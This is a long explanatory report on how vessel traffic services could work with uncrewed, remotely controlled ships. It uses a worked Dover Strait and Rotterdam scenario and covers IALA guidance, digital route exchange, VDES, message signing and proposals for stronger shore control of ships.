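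The closest recent parallel is at Gibraltar. A remote centre supervised the 16-metre *DriX O-16* as it passed through that strait in 2025 on a six-day voyage from France to Portugal, according to a company release published by Naval News (2025). All these craft are far too small to have to report at Dover, and they can stop or turn in much less distance than a cargo ship needs.

### Taking the *Alder* through

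The *Alder* is heading north-east for Rotterdam, so it uses the French lane. The reporting area is about 65 miles long, and the ship takalmost five and a half hours to cross it at 12 knots. An operator in Ålesund is in direct control throughout. The crossing is longer than an ordinary four-hour watch, so the centre should plan to change operators on a quiet stretch.

The master of the *Seafrontier* had been on the bridge for over 14 hours and was probably tired when the ship collided with the *Huayang Endeavour*, according to Port Technology's *MAIB Reports on Dover Strait Vessel Crash*. A centre ashore has less excuse for leaving a tired person on duty.

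Ten minutes before the ship reaches the reporting line, the operator calls Gris-Nez on channel 13 through the ship's own radio. None of the report's required contents depend on where the operator is, but the list has no item for whether anyone is aboard or for a telephone number at the operator's centre. A sensible operator would mention both under "any other circumstances affecting normal navigation".

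The operator then has to keep a radio watch for calls from Gris-Nez and from other ships. This is practical, since the *Maxlimer*'s shore operator could use the vessel's radio remotely. But the COLREGs require a lookout by hearing as well as by sight, and fog signals are not sent by radio, so the *Alder* also needs outside microphones and a person or system to monitor them.

A ferry from Calais doing 20 knots turns to cross the lane from the *Alder*'s right, so the *Alder* must give way. If the ferry turns a mile and a half outside the lane when the *Alder* is a mile inside it, and neither changes course or speed, they will collide in seven and a half minutes. If the *Alder* has to start turning when they are two miles apart, as in the earlier example, the operator has a little over two minutes to recognise the danger and decide. Using the middle of the lane gives the operator more time and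 has no drawback. If the *Alder* had been near the edge, the ferry would already have been too close when it turned.

The operator should not try to settle the matter by radio. In the *Seafrontier* case, MAIB called the use of VHF "inappropriate", partly because of how long it took before anyone acted effectively.

The crossing rule applies only to vessels "in sight of one another", which the COLREGs define as one being observed visually from the other. Zwolak and colleagues ask whether a camera image sent ashore counts as visual observation. If it does not, the rules for restricted visibility might apply, and under those neither ship has a right to hold its course. Read literally, though, the definition should be met if the ferry's officer can see the *Alder*. The question is more serious when two ships meet and neither has anyone aboard.

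Between April and September, as many as 12 people may be swimming the Channel at once, each with a support boat. These boats normally carry AIS and the stations broadcast their whereabouts, so the *Alder*'s operator should know about them well in advance. An inflatable dinghy without AIS is much harder to detect early. *Dover Strait crossings* warns that large ships must commit to a course long before they can detect a small craft by radar or eye.

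Remote control makes this worse. Felski and Zwolak found that distances were hard to judge from camera images and that the operator's most valuable sensor was radar, which can miss small boats. Under Rule 10, the dinghy must not impede the *Alder*, but the *Alder* still has to avoid hitting it, and the ship's master must still help if the people in the dinghy are in danger. The operator should report the dinghy to Gris-Nez, which also coordinates rescues. Dover similarly does both jobs, and *Witness Statement of Stuart Downs* (2024) describes its traffic and rescue teams as separate but working in the same room.

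The connection to Ålesund now fails, and the *Alder* has to begin its fallback. Stopping in the lane would be the worst choice, because a ship two miles behind at 18 knots would reach it in less than seven minutes, compared with 20 minutes if the *Alder* kept going at 12 knots.

Leaving the lane is better. *MGN 364* accepts that a ship may anchor in a separation zone or an inshore zone for its own safety, for instance when its engine or steering has failed. A lost link is not among its examples but would probably qualify. However, the French inshore zone ends at Cap Gris-Nez. Beyond the cape, the *Alder* would have to turn left across its own lane to reach the separation zone, or right towards the Calais ferries. Its software must therefore specify a different refuge for each stretch of the strait.

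The *Alder* should also warn other ships, but the usual signal may not fit. Under the COLREGs, the lights for a ship "not under command" are only for a ship that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances. The *Alder* can still steer. Its owner could reasonably argue that software without approval to handle this traffic alone cannot manoeuvre as required, but that argument is awkward because the ship has just changed lanes neatly by itself.

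If Gris-Nez calls to say that the *Alder* appears to be breaking Rule 10, the master is supposed to check the ship's course and position and correct them at once. But the master is in Ålesund and can't do either until the link to the ship returns.

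## How can a traffic service communicate with a ship that has no one aboard?

The operator in Ålesund uses a satellite link to answer Gris-Nez through the *Alder*'s own radio, so an officer at Gris-Nez might not notice that the bridge is empty. If the link fails, the radio still receives calls, but nobody can hear them.

Services and ships can also exchange data, such as a route or an arrival time, which software can read without a person listening. According to IMO's *Initial Descriptions of Maritime Services in the Context of E-Navigation*, digital messages could complement or replace voice, partly to reduce miscommunication and information overload. A written arrival time is harder to misunderstand than a spoken one, especially when neither speaker is using their first language. But when a service sends a data message to one ship, other ships don't receive it.

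### What other ships overhear

Everyone on a traffic service's radio channel transmits and listens on the same frequency, so a call to one ship also reaches all the others.

Suppose the *Alder* is nearing Rotterdam at 12 knots with a container ship two miles behind it, doing 18. The port's traffic service asks the *Alder* to slow to about 9½ knots because a tanker is coming out. The container ship will now draw level in 14 minutes instead of 20. If the service makes the request by voice, the officer on the container ship hears it and can slow down too or plan to pass wider. If it sends the request as data, that officer finds out from radar and AIS only once the *Alder* is slowing, and still doesn't know why or for how long. A few minutes' notice could matter a good deal before a bend in a narrow channel, though it hardly matters in open water.

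Overhearing also lets others catch mistakes. If the service tells the *Alder* the wrong departure time for the tanker, the pilot aboard the tanker can correct it immediately.

The *Alder* would also miss conversations between other vessels, such as a ferry and a tug, if it relied on data, because its software would not follow them. The operator in Ålesund can listen through the ship's radio, but someone supervising three ships in three traffic areas would have to listen to three channels at once. Speech recognition might help, but accents, static and half-finished sentences are normal on these channels.

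A service could restore some of this by broadcasting its data messages to every ship in range. But only ships with the right equipment would receive them, and their officers would have to look at a screen to read them, whereas they can hear a voice while looking out of the window.

### What IALA drafted

IALA wrote most of the existing guidance for traffic services assuming that ships have people aboard who talk by radio. Its draft guideline *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024) is for waters where that is no longer true of every ship.

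Under the draft, a traffic service's software would show the operator at every moment who is in command of each ship and how to reach them. For the *Alder*, this information changes when a master boards near Rotterdam, and calls meant for the master should then go to the bridge instead of Ålesund. Ordinary AIS position reports have no field for this information. IALA's *Implications of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships from a VTS Perspective* (2022), an earlier discussion paper, assumed that autonomous ships would have to broadcast who or what was in command.

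The service would also have to deal with more than one remote operations centre, and know when several might control the same ship. A working draft that IALA prepared for its September 2024 committee meeting went further and called for the service to know which centre was in command. An operator needs to know this because, if control of the *Alder* is passing from Ålesund to Vancouver when the service calls, both centres may hear the call and each may leave the other to answer.

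Voice and data messages would have the same meaning and intent, and a service might send both in parallel. This is the draft's solution to the problem of overhearing. It is reasonable, but the operator has to prepare each message twice unless software produces one version from the other. The two versions can also disagree, and the draft has no rule for deciding which is right if, for example, the voice message gives an arrival time of 16:30 and the data message gives 16:13. The working draft had included a standard message structure, which would have made such mismatches easier to detect, but IALA left it out of the final text.

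Finally, if a ship and its centre lost contact, the service could receive and display information from the centre. This could be very useful in the Dover Strait. After the link fails, Ålesund cannot see the *Alder* but knows what it is programmed to do. Ålesund could telephone this information to Gris-Nez, which can see the ship on radar but doesn't know where it is heading. Gris-Nez could then tell other ships which way the *Alder* was going to turn.

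The draft mostly lists capabilities, with little on how to achieve them. A service could ignore it and still claim to comply with the IALA recommendation it supported.

### Why it never became a guideline

IALA's committee on traffic services worked on the subject from March 2021 and finished the draft in September 2024, but IALA's Council did not approve it that December. IALA's *Update on additional guidance on interaction between VTS and participating ships* (2025) explains that some councillors wanted one combined guideline on autonomous ships, with annexes, instead of a separate one from each committee. The traffic committee noted "with concern" that nobody had objected to the content.

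In March 2025 the committee suspended its work on autonomous ships because IALA's policy panel had asked it to wait for an overarching recommendation. At the same meeting it began new guidance on interaction between traffic services and participating ships in general, which could address many of the same issues.

In December 2025, IALA issued a recommendation on digital services for "vessels of varying levels of autonomy", which may be the one the committee was waiting for. IALA's list of papers the committee approved from then until September 2026 includes no guideline on dealing with autonomous ships, so the MASS Code took effect in July 2026 without one.

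At its June 2026 session, the IALA Council approved a related guideline, G1199 on digital communications, discussed autonomous ships, and gave its secretariat a task on them (IALA, 2026). The next session ended in Guangzhou on 4 December 2026, and by the following day IALA had not announced any decision from it on autonomous ships.

G1199 describes the functions that digital messages should serve. The step-by-step examples are in a separate document, IALA's *Use Cases for VTS Digital Communications* (2026), so that the committee can revise them more easily. That document lists eleven services but gives worked sequences for only two, route exchange and traffic clearance, with three more in preparation. The service for helping a ship that is lost or damaged has none so far, so the examples cover planning much better than emergencies.

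### Sending a route

Route exchange lets a traffic service see where a ship intends to go, while radar and AIS show only where it is and how it is moving. In IALA's basic sequence:

1. A mariner plans the route and loads it into the ship's electronic chart system.
2. The chart system sends the route to the exchange service before departure, or by whatever deadline the local rules set.
3. The exchange service checks that the route includes the ship's identity, its waypoints and the time at each, how far the ship may stray from each leg, and where it will start each turn.
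4. It passes the route to the traffic service and automatically returns a "received" message.
5. The traffic service's staff can then display the route and accept it, recommend a change or send it back with comments.

The automatic message in step 4 shows only that the route has arrived. If a person at the traffic service later accepts the route, the service sends a separate acknowledgement, which appears on the ship's chart system. An operator is more likely to confuse the two when no one is aboard, because the ship's computer can return "received" within a second even if nobody in Ålesund has looked at the screen.

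IALA's sequences are written for a mariner with a planning station. For the *Alder*, that station could be in Ålesund, but the traffic service needs the route the ship is following. If Ålesund sends Rotterdam a new route and the link to the ship fails before the ship receives it, the traffic service will have a plan that the ship does not. The centre should therefore send the route to the port only after the ship confirms that it has the same version.

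A ship can also send its route to several traffic services and get different recommendations. One might ask the *Alder* to arrive later, and the next might ask it to arrive earlier. IALA leaves it to the ship to adjust its route, so the remote operator of an uncrewed ship has another negotiation to conduct.

### Asking for clearance

To get traffic clearance, the ship sends its planned arrival or departure time and asks permission to proceed. The service approves the plan if it is suitable. Otherwise it refuses or proposes another time, and the ship either accepts that time or submits a new plan. Once both sides agree, the service sends its approval and the ship proceeds. If bad weather or a delay later disrupts an approved plan, either side can ask to amend it, and the ship submits a new request.

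An approval of this kind is closer to a booking than to an approval in aviation, since it does not keep other ships out of the *Alder*'s way. It is still useful to a ship with nobody aboard, because the operator can settle the arrival time hours ahead, when there is time to think, instead of by radio at the harbour entrance.

Fintraffic VTS, Finland's traffic service provider, built a clearance service from IALA's specification and reported problems with the documents. It asked for clarification so that everyone would implement the service in the same way. Consistency matters a great deal for software, because a program may reject or, worse, misread an odd message that an officer could ask about. IALA's committee has since approved two further versions of the specification, the latest in autumn 2026.

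### The VHF Data Exchange System

The clearance service specified in IALA (2025) does not depend on a particular technology, so a ship could exchange these messages over the internet, using a satellite or mobile phone network, or over the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), which sends data by maritime radio.

VDES grew out of AIS, whose two main channels were at risk of overloading as people found more uses for them, according to IALA (2017). AIS divides each minute on a channel into 2,250 slots, and a position report needs only one. A detailed route of five kilobytes would need more than 200, or about a tenth of the channel's capacity. If ten ships sent their routes in the same minute, there would be no room for position reports.

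VDES keeps AIS and adds separate channels for other data. At its fastest it carries about 307,000 bits a second, 32 times as much as an AIS channel, so the same route could take a fraction of a second to send. Speeds fall with distance and interference. ITU (2022), the technical standard from the UN's telecommunications agency, gives AIS priority, so sending many routes should not crowd out position reports. VDES reaches a few tens of miles from a tall coastal mast, and its satellite component can cover ships further out.

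In May 2026 IMO adopted performance standards for VDES equipment on ships and a resolution bringing the system into its rules. In June IALA introduced a label that identifies the format of each message's contents, so the receiving computer can distinguish a route from other data.

For the *Alder*, the choice of path matters most when the link to Ålesund is down:

| Path from the traffic service | Reaches the ship? | Reaches Ålesund? | Do nearby ships receive it? |
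|---|---|---|---|
| VHF voice | Yes, but the software may not understand it | No | Yes |
| VDES broadcast | Yes | No | Only those with VDES |
| Internet message to the centre | No | Yes | No |
| Telephone call to the centre | No | Yes | No |

No single communication path meets every need. Only VDES could give the ship's software a message it can read at that point, for example that a ferry ahead has stopped. The software would have to be able to use the message without an operator's approval, and its owner would have to decide which messages it may act on. Looking more carefully after a hazard warning seems fairly safe, but accepting a new route from outside is much riskier.

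### Asking the *Alder* to slow down

Suppose that at 14:00 the *Alder* is 24 miles from Rotterdam's pilot station and due there at 16:00. The link is working, and the port offers route exchange. The traffic service asks for the ship to arrive half an hour later because of the outgoing tanker. Whether the service should be able to order this is a separate question. The exchange below follows IALA's sequence for recommending a route, with voice messages and a final check added.

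| Time | What happens | What the traffic service now knows |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The traffic operator changes the arrival time on the *Alder*'s route to 16:30, sends it, and makes the same request on the radio channel | Nothing yet |
| 14:01 | The receiving computer returns "received" | The message has arrived |
| 14:05 | In Ålesund, the operator checks the traffic behind and the ship's slowest safe speed, and the master approves the new plan | Nothing more |
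| 14:06 | Ålesund sends back the revised route and says on the channel that the ship will slow down | A person has agreed |
| 14:07 | The traffic operator acknowledges the revised route | Both sides have the same plan |
| 14:08 | Ålesund orders the lower speed, and the ship confirms the order to Ålesund | Nothing more |
| 14:15 | Radar and AIS show the ship doing about 9½ knots | The ship has slowed down |

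By 14:08 the ship has covered 1.6 miles. It has 142 minutes to cover the remaining 22.4 miles, which works out to the 9½ knots. The container ship's crew has heard the request and the answer, so it knows what to expect.

IALA's sequence ends when the new route appears on the traffic service's display. The ship may still not follow the agreed plan, for instance if the order from Ålesund never reaches the engine, so the operator should check the ship's speed before giving the tanker its departure time. On a crewed ship, the officer who agrees to slow down can usually reach the engine control.

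The operator in Ålesund might also refuse, perhaps because the ship would steer badly in a crosswind at that speed. IALA allows for a refusal but does not specify what the ship then sends. The operator should give the reason and the slowest acceptable speed, probably by voice, so the port does not have to guess them.

No reply would be worse than a refusal. If nobody in Ålesund read the message until 15:30, the *Alder* would have an hour to cover the last six miles. It would have to slow to 6 knots, and a loaded bulk carrier may be hard to steer at that speed. A traffic service could avoid this by setting a time limit for replies. If no person replied within, say, five minutes, the traffic operator would call by voice and then telephone the centre.

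### False messages

Anyone with a cheap VHF radio can claim to be a traffic service. Because the channel is shared, the real operator will probably hear the impostor and object, but a false data message sent to one ship might go unnoticed by everyone else.

The usual defence is a digital signature. The traffic service's computer calculates a code from the message and a secret key, then sends the code with the message. The ship uses a matching public key to check the code. If someone has changed the arrival time by even a minute, the check fails. A trusted organisation also issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to Rotterdam's traffic service.

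Ordinary AIS has no room for digital signatures. A common type is 512 bits long, about three times as long as the position report it would protect. VDES has more capacity, and IALA's *Guidelines* has covered VDES authentication since June 2025. One candidate for providing the certificates is the Maritime Connectivity Platform, a system for giving ships and shore services verifiable identities. IALA's *Report on the Digital@Sea International Seminar* (2026) includes a Fintraffic speaker's presentation on the platform, and in June IALA's Council noted a study of whether IALA could run its own version.

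A valid signature shows who sent a message, but the message may still be wrong or out of date. An attacker could record a genuine request to slow down and send it again the next day, so each message needs a time and a serial number. Someone could also steal a key, or an honest operator could select the wrong ship. Even if the Vancouver remote operations centre has a genuine certificate, it should not be able to agree to a new route for the *Alder* while the Ålesund centre has control. The traffic service would have to check the certificate against an up-to-date record of who is in command, which IALA's stalled draft was meant to provide.

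Signatures also cannot correct a false position. If someone interferes with the satellite signals that the *Alder* uses to navigate, the ship may sign and send a position that is two miles off. The traffic service can compare that position with its own radar, which does not depend on the ship's sensors, so it is probably better placed than Ålesund to notice the error. It should then call by voice and say where it sees the ship.

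The operator in Ålesund helps protect against all these attacks. A forged request to slow down achieves little if the operator has to accept it and can telephone the port first. The danger is greater when the link is down and the ship's software is deciding alone. The software may then also be unable to check whether a certificate has been cancelled, which is another reason to have it treat outside messages as information only.

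### Ports without the equipment

The *Alder* could exchange routes with one port and have only a voice channel at the next. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, has named cybersecurity and the global "digital divide" among the challenges of digital shipping, according to Marine Link. IMO is preparing a digitalisation strategy for its Assembly at the end of 2027, so a common level of equipment is unlikely before then.

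Two ports that both have digital services may still run different versions of the clearance specification or use exchanged routes for different purposes. IALA's *Draft Guideline on Digital Route Exchange Within VTS Operations*, proposed by China, includes a section on harmonising practice between neighbouring services.

IALA's draft would have had both ships and traffic services keep voice as well as data. Even with a data link, an owner would still need someone who can speak good English on the radio whenever the ship is in a traffic area. A port will find the extra cost of digital equipment hard to justify while few of its visiting ships need digital messages. Route exchange and clearance are useful to crewed ships too, which is probably the best reason to expect ports to buy the equipment.

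Fishing boats and yachts will be the last to have route exchange. A traffic service can reach many of them only by VHF radio. Even if the *Alder*, the container ship and the tanker exchange routes perfectly, somebody will still have to tell the fishing boat between them by voice that the *Alder* is slowing down.

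## Should shore authorities direct ships as controllers direct aircraft?

When Rotterdam's traffic service asked the *Alder* to arrive half an hour later, the operator in Ålesund could have refused. An airline pilot would normally have to follow a similar instruction from a controller. Several researchers and public bodies want traffic services to have more of the controller's power, partly because some ships in their areas will have nobody aboard. IALA's *Future VTS* (2022), a discussion paper, reports a worldwide trend towards managing ships more actively and predicts that the work will move "from service to supervision".

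### How much could the shore decide?

| Shore power | What the service does | Equipment | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Notices conflicts earlier and tells the ships | More sensors and software that predicts tracks | Present rules are enough |
| Organised passage plans | Compares ships' plans in advance and has some of them changed | Route exchange, or staff who enter plans received by voice | Present rules in ports and the territorial sea, IMO's approval or the ships' consent further out |
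| Reserved lanes or time slots | Keeps a route or a period free for particular ships | Charted routes, alarms on ships' displays and close monitoring | National rules near the coast, IMO's approval for international routes |
| Binding central control | Assigns courses and speeds and keeps ships apart | Reliable tracking of everything afloat and a dependable link to every ship | Changes to the COLREGs and new rules on liability |

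The tanker *Cedar* and the coaster *Rowan*, on crossing courses 18 minutes from a collision, show the difference. With better software, the operator might notice the conflict half an hour ahead and tell both ships, but the *Rowan*'s master would still decide what to do. Lundberg, Johannesson and Bång (2025) used Swedish incident reports and workshops with operators to develop this kind of support for shore staff. Engineers in Norway's IMAT project, described by SINTEF, tested a way to support ships directly, using shore sensors that give autonomous vessels information to supplement their own.

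If both ships had filed passage plans two hours ahead, software could have shown that they were due at the same point at the same minute. The service could then ask the *Rowan* to arrive ten minutes later, when the *Cedar* would be two miles past the crossing. With 24 miles to go, the *Rowan* would only have to slow from 12 knots to 11, but with 18 minutes to go it would have to slow to less than 8. Crewed ships without route exchange could give their plans by radio, so this arrangement suits mixed traffic. Plans still go wrong, and the European project ACCSEAS developed and tested a tool that an operator could use to send ships a suggested route once a traffic situation was developing, as its *Service Description* (2015) explains.

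Time slots would reserve the crossing for one ship at a time, but they would reduce capacity. About 150 ships a day go each way through the Dover Strait, not counting ferries, and ten-minute slots would provide only 144 places. Five-minute slots would provide 288 but would be hard to keep to. On a 25-hour approach at 12 knots, a ship that averaged 0.04 knots too slow would arrive five minutes late. The service would have to keep reassigning slots as ships came closer.

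Under central control, the operator would give the *Rowan* a heading, as an air traffic controller gives one to an aircraft. An uncrewed ship's software could receive the order directly, while a crewed ship's officer would hear it by radio and might see a yacht that the operator could not. The COLREGs would have to specify whether the order or the give-way rule took precedence. Otherwise one ship might follow the order while the other expected it to follow the rule.

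IALA's paper concludes that traffic services can modernise without changes to the SOLAS regulation on them or to IMO's guidelines, although they depend on changes to other rules, such as the COLREGs. This conclusion is plausible for passage plans and clearances, which the paper lists among the ways a service manages traffic. It is much less plausible for binding control, because IMO's guidelines leave the master ultimately responsible for the ship.

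### Permission to "use the water"

Norway already directs ships to some extent. In its traffic service areas, a ship needs permission to enter, leave port or anchor, and the traffic centre can attach conditions, such as when to depart or which route to follow. IALA's *Developments with Autonomous Ships* (2022) lists two ships with automated functions that need this permission, the *Yara Birkeland* at Brevik and the ferry *Bastø Fosen VI* at Horten. Traffic service staff also joined simulator sessions to practise talking to the control room of the ASKO ships.

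The centre at Brevik covers the approaches to an industrial area. Gas tankers and other ships with hazardous cargo make up much of the traffic there, according to the Norwegian Coastal Administration's *Horten VTS centre*. An operator at Brevik can keep a gas tanker from meeting another large ship in a narrow channel by making one of them wait. It makes little difference whether the ship has a crew, because the master or remote operator only has to accept a time and a route, and the centre does not steer the ship.

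The rules apply mainly to vessels of 24 metres or more, according to the Norwegian Coastal Administration's *Vessel Traffic Service (VTS)*. The survey vessel *Reach Remote 1* is just long enough, but most pleasure boats are too short.

Norway has also tried to make ships' routes easier to predict. In a 2015 trial reported by Marine Link, the ferry *Stavangerfjord* began sharing its route digitally with the coastal administration. The administration began publishing standard digital routes in 2018, starting with the Oslofjord. In a presentation on the routes, Klingsheim says they are usually limited to ships up to 150 metres long with a draught of up to 9 metres. The *Alder* is just short enough but might be too deep when loaded. If most crewed ships followed such routes, an uncrewed ship's software would be much better able to predict where they would turn.

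### Relling's studies

The most detailed proposal for a stronger traffic service comes from Tore Relling. *A socio-technical perspective on the future Vessel Traffic Services* (Relling, Praetorius and Hareide, 2019) describes two ways to prepare for autonomous ships. Engineers could try to make the ships behave exactly like crewed ones, so that traffic services could carry on as before, or the authorities could change the traffic system as well. The three researchers prefer the second approach. They also point out that ships and traffic services are independent organisations that cooperate, so the system's designers must choose carefully what to control.

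Relling, who had a background in aviation, began the research for the thesis *A systems perspective on maritime autonomy* (2020) by looking for objective measures of safety. The available measures did not match what the participants meant by "safe", so the research relied on their judgement.

Earlier in the work, Relling studied how operators at the Kvitsøy centre, on Norway's west coast, deal with complicated traffic. They relied on experience, teamwork, communication and knowledge of their organisation. Relling explains this with a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, under which a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different situations to handle. Standard routes would make the situations less varied, but a rigid set of orders would also limit the operators' responses, and they need flexibility when a ship does something unexpected.

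The final study concerned an automated ship with nobody aboard, in a scenario set in 2025. It began with a workshop in which experts worked out what the future traffic system might look like, followed by a simulation of future traffic. Coastal administration staff then helped to design the new service. The resulting prototype had four parts: the automated ship, its shore control centre, a conventional ship and the traffic service. NTNU's *A systems perspective on maritime autonomy*, a set of slides on the project, lists the measures that came out of it:

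- Crewed ships would make much more use of standard routes and traffic separation schemes. Pilots would board away from places where routes cross or traffic is heavy.
- Automated ships would have routes of their own. These would appear on other ships' electronic charts, with an alarm for any ship that entered one.
- The authorities would approve each type of automated ship in advance. The traffic service would then use time slots and clear each departure.
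- An automated ship would have to follow a set route and speed, carry backups for its critical equipment, and hold its position if the shore centre stopped it. A special AIS label and a conspicuous hull colour would identify it.

The *Alder* would not qualify, because it cannot hold its position. The slides also suggest assessing whether an automated ship has "limited ability to manoeuvre". If such a ship counted as restricted under the COLREGs, other powered ships would generally have to keep out of its way. But the COLREGs reserve that status for ships restricted by the nature of their work, such as dredgers, so IMO would probably have to change the definition.

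Relling, Lützhöft and colleagues (2021), in *The contribution of Vessel Traffic Services to safe coexistence*, conclude that the service should take "tactical responsibility" for planning traffic instead of solving problems as they arise. It would deal with the *Cedar* and the *Rowan* when they filed their plans, rather than waiting until they were 18 minutes apart. They argue that more standardised traffic would already help crewed ships and would be essential once automated ships joined them. According to the slides, responsibility for keeping ships apart would also no longer be divided as it is now.

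One participant said of the changes, "this is not difficult, we could do it tomorrow". The remark is some evidence that the changes are feasible, because people from the coastal administration would know what their centres can manage, and Norway already uses clearances and standard routes. It is much weaker evidence that the measures would prevent collisions, since the study relies on what participants considered safe. Reserving routes for automated ships would also leave less room for other vessels, and ferries and fishing boats would still have to cross those routes. The most important test, with uncrewed ships, had not happened by the end of 2025, and the ships in Massterly's trial still have crews.

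### How operators treat a remotely controlled ship

Traffic operators may become stricter even if nobody gives them new powers. *The Role of VTS Operators in New Maritime Safety Situations* (Baldauf, Kitada and Froholdt, 2023) describes a pilot study with 14 working operators at the simulator centre in Warnemünde. The half-hour exercise was based on recorded traffic in the German Bight and included two ships on crossing courses. Both ships had crews in the first run. In the second, one was controlled remotely from Indonesia, and its replies took 15 to 20 seconds longer.

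The published comparison covers two operators in each run. The times are minutes before the ships' closest approach.

| | Both ships crewed | One ship remotely controlled |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | 12 and 12 | 17 and 12 |
| First instruction | One operator at 4, the other gave only advice | 8 and 8 |

The operators intervened earlier and more forcefully when one ship was remotely controlled. One explained that they trusted the vessel and the people controlling it less than a crewed ship. But the ships also approached each other faster in the second run, which may have worried the operators too. Twelve minutes before the closest approach, the ships were 3.25 miles apart in the first run and 5.3 in the second, so they were closing at roughly 16 and 26 knots. By the second run, the operators had also already seen a similar encounter.

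Two minutes after instructing a ship to change course, both operators told it to keep or return to its original course. One participant thought everyone had agreed what the remotely controlled ship would do, but suspected that its control centre had already sent it the order to turn. A delay of a few seconds can therefore lead a ship to act differently from what the traffic service has just agreed.

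The remotely controlled ship also drew operators' attention away from other traffic. One operator estimated that it took up about 80% of their attention. Another complained that other ships started talking on the channel while the service waited for a reply. Baldauf and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may lessen as such ships become familiar.

Operators with stronger powers would also need more skill. Janssen, Baldauf and Claresta, in *From Ship to Shore*, surveyed 22 traffic operators in three countries, at least 18 of whom held a seagoing licence. Most considered experience at sea important for the job, partly because it helps an operator judge how close two ships can safely pass. However, some countries are getting fewer applicants. Most of the operators thought that simulator training and time in the job could, or might, replace sea experience. This is more plausible for operators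 who give ships information than for those who order them to turn.

### An Italian design for guiding ships

*An Outlook on the Future Marine Traffic Management System for Autonomous Ships* (Martelli, Virdis and colleagues, 2021) proposes much more central control. A shore centre would collect data from ships and coastal sensors, identify obstacles with artificial intelligence, and send each ship in the area a navigation strategy. Each autonomous ship's own system would turn the strategy into a course and follow it. People at the centre would watch through augmented-reality displays and could intervene if something failed.

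Each ship would also keep its own collision-avoidance system. If any part of the shore system broke down, the ship could still detect an obstacle and steer around it, though without coordinating its manoeuvre with other ships. This safeguard is sensible, but it means that owners could not save money by leaving sensors or software off the ship.

The researchers propose testing the system with a computer model of a ship and a small-scale physical ship, because no full-scale setting is available. Such a test could show whether the shore centre and the ship exchange data properly and whether the ship follows its new course. But a small ship in controlled water cannot show how a ferry's officers would react when an autonomous ship changed course on the centre's orders, or whether the centre would notice a wooden boat, which are the main difficulties in mixed traffic.

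### The American plan for a marine airspace

*Marine Traffic Regulation*, a chapter of a 1994 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, compares shipping with 17 features of the National Airspace System, the American network for controlling aircraft. The committee concluded that similar control of ships was technically possible but would not work with the way shipping was then organised.

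Part of the difficulty was legal authority. American aircraft made over 95% of commercial landings and take-offs in the United States, but about 95% of the ships in the country's foreign trade flew other flags. The government could set training requirements for its airline pilots but not for the officers on most of those ships. Coast Guard staff also had less time to gain experience on shore, because they usually moved to another post after three or four years, while air traffic controllers stayed in the job much longer.

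One of the committee's three options was a looser network organised like the airspace system, though it would not necessarily give ships orders. It would link existing traffic services, Coast Guard offices and perhaps pilots' dispatch offices. Ships would use standard procedures everywhere, and ports could share information about ships' performance and near misses. The committee expected this to be fairly quick and cheap because many of the parts already existed. The other two options were to add more traffic services or to have pilots direct ships from shore.

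Pilots in a few ports already did the last of these, mostly for smaller ships in bad weather. In the 1970s a pilot died while bringing a foreign ship into the Thames, and a watchkeeper at the London traffic service talked the ship to an anchorage despite severe language difficulties. But the committee doubted that one person ashore could direct more than one vessel at a time in waters where ships need a pilot.

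The United States never built the network. The Coast Guard was already planning new traffic services under a programme called VTS 2000, which could have supplied much of the equipment. The National Academies reported an early cost estimate of \$260 million to \$310 million for 17 ports, plus \$42 million a year to run them. GAO's *Marine Safety* (1996), testimony from Congress's audit office, found that most of the main interested parties considered the programme too expensive and opposed paying for it through fees.

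Congress ended the contracts in September 1996, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. It then authorised \$1 million for the Coast Guard to determine what users needed, GAO reports. The smaller programme that followed went port by port. Marine Link's *VTS System Aims to Increase Port Security* (2003) describes three new systems, for New York, Houston–Galveston and Port Arthur, at a combined cost of about \$24 million. VTS 2000 failed over money and local support, so its end is little evidence of whether linking the ports would have made ships safer. Its failure does suggest that a government should settle who pays before it designs a similar system.

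### What more control would gain, and what it would cost

A traffic service can often see a conflict that no single ship can. IALA's draft guideline on autonomous ships recognised that a service often has more information than an individual ship, crewed or not. This matters most when several ships meet at once. The American committee noted that the COLREGs are clear about two ships but less precise about three or more. A ferry that turns to avoid the *Alder* may end up in the path of a container ship, and the three crews may have different ideas about who should move first. Someone who can see all three ships could settle the order before any of them had to turn.

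The usual objection to shore control is that the master knows the ship best. The committee gave the example of a port official suddenly closing a channel while a loaded tanker is in it with the current behind it. The tanker may be unable to stop, anchor or turn around, so obeying could be more dangerous than carrying on, yet the master might feel obliged to obey. This is a good argument against late orders about manoeuvres, but it hardly applies to a service that keeps the tanker at its berth until the channel is clear.

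Liability also depends on the type of order. A mistaken delay to a departure mostly costs money, but if a service orders a turn that puts a ship aground, the owner will want compensation from the authority. The committee thought governments might need to consider limits on what operators and services owe. Governments already accept this kind of risk for air traffic control, so it does not rule out control at sea. But they would need to settle liability before introducing such control, or operators might hesitate to give an urgent order.

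Freedom of navigation would limit central control of ships, mostly outside ports. The IMO could approve a scheme with stronger control for an international strait, as it has approved traffic lanes and ship reporting. Approval would probably take years, and some governments would worry that other countries might use the same powers to keep their ships out.

The number of staff needed depends almost entirely on what the service decides for ships. At 12 knots a ship takes about five and a half hours to cross the Dover reporting area, so roughly 68 through ships are in it at any moment. If each ship needed its own controller, and each post took 5.7 people to staff, as in the MUNIN estimate, the strait would need nearly 390 controllers, or about 40 if one controller could direct ten ships. Two officers a shift are enough at Dover today because they do not steer any of the ships. Software that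 compares passage plans would add some work for them, but far less than directing the ships would.

A central system can also fail everywhere at once. Ships that can still follow the COLREGs can fall back on them, as in the Italian design, but only if their crews and software keep using the rules regularly. After the Coast Guard closed its New York traffic service in 1988, mariners who had come to depend on it had to return to less precise ways of telling one another where they were going. A sudden failure would give crews no time to adjust. The danger would be greater if the authority had used its control to let ships sail closer together.

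Small craft are the hardest problem. Norway's permission system mostly leaves out vessels under 24 metres, and a time slot for the *Alder* would not keep a kayak out of the channel. A port could close a narrow entrance to small boats while a large ship passes, but nobody could keep small boats out of the Dover Strait all day. The ship needs to see and avoid boats the controller does not know about, whatever the controller orders.

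### When a traffic service could have seen it coming

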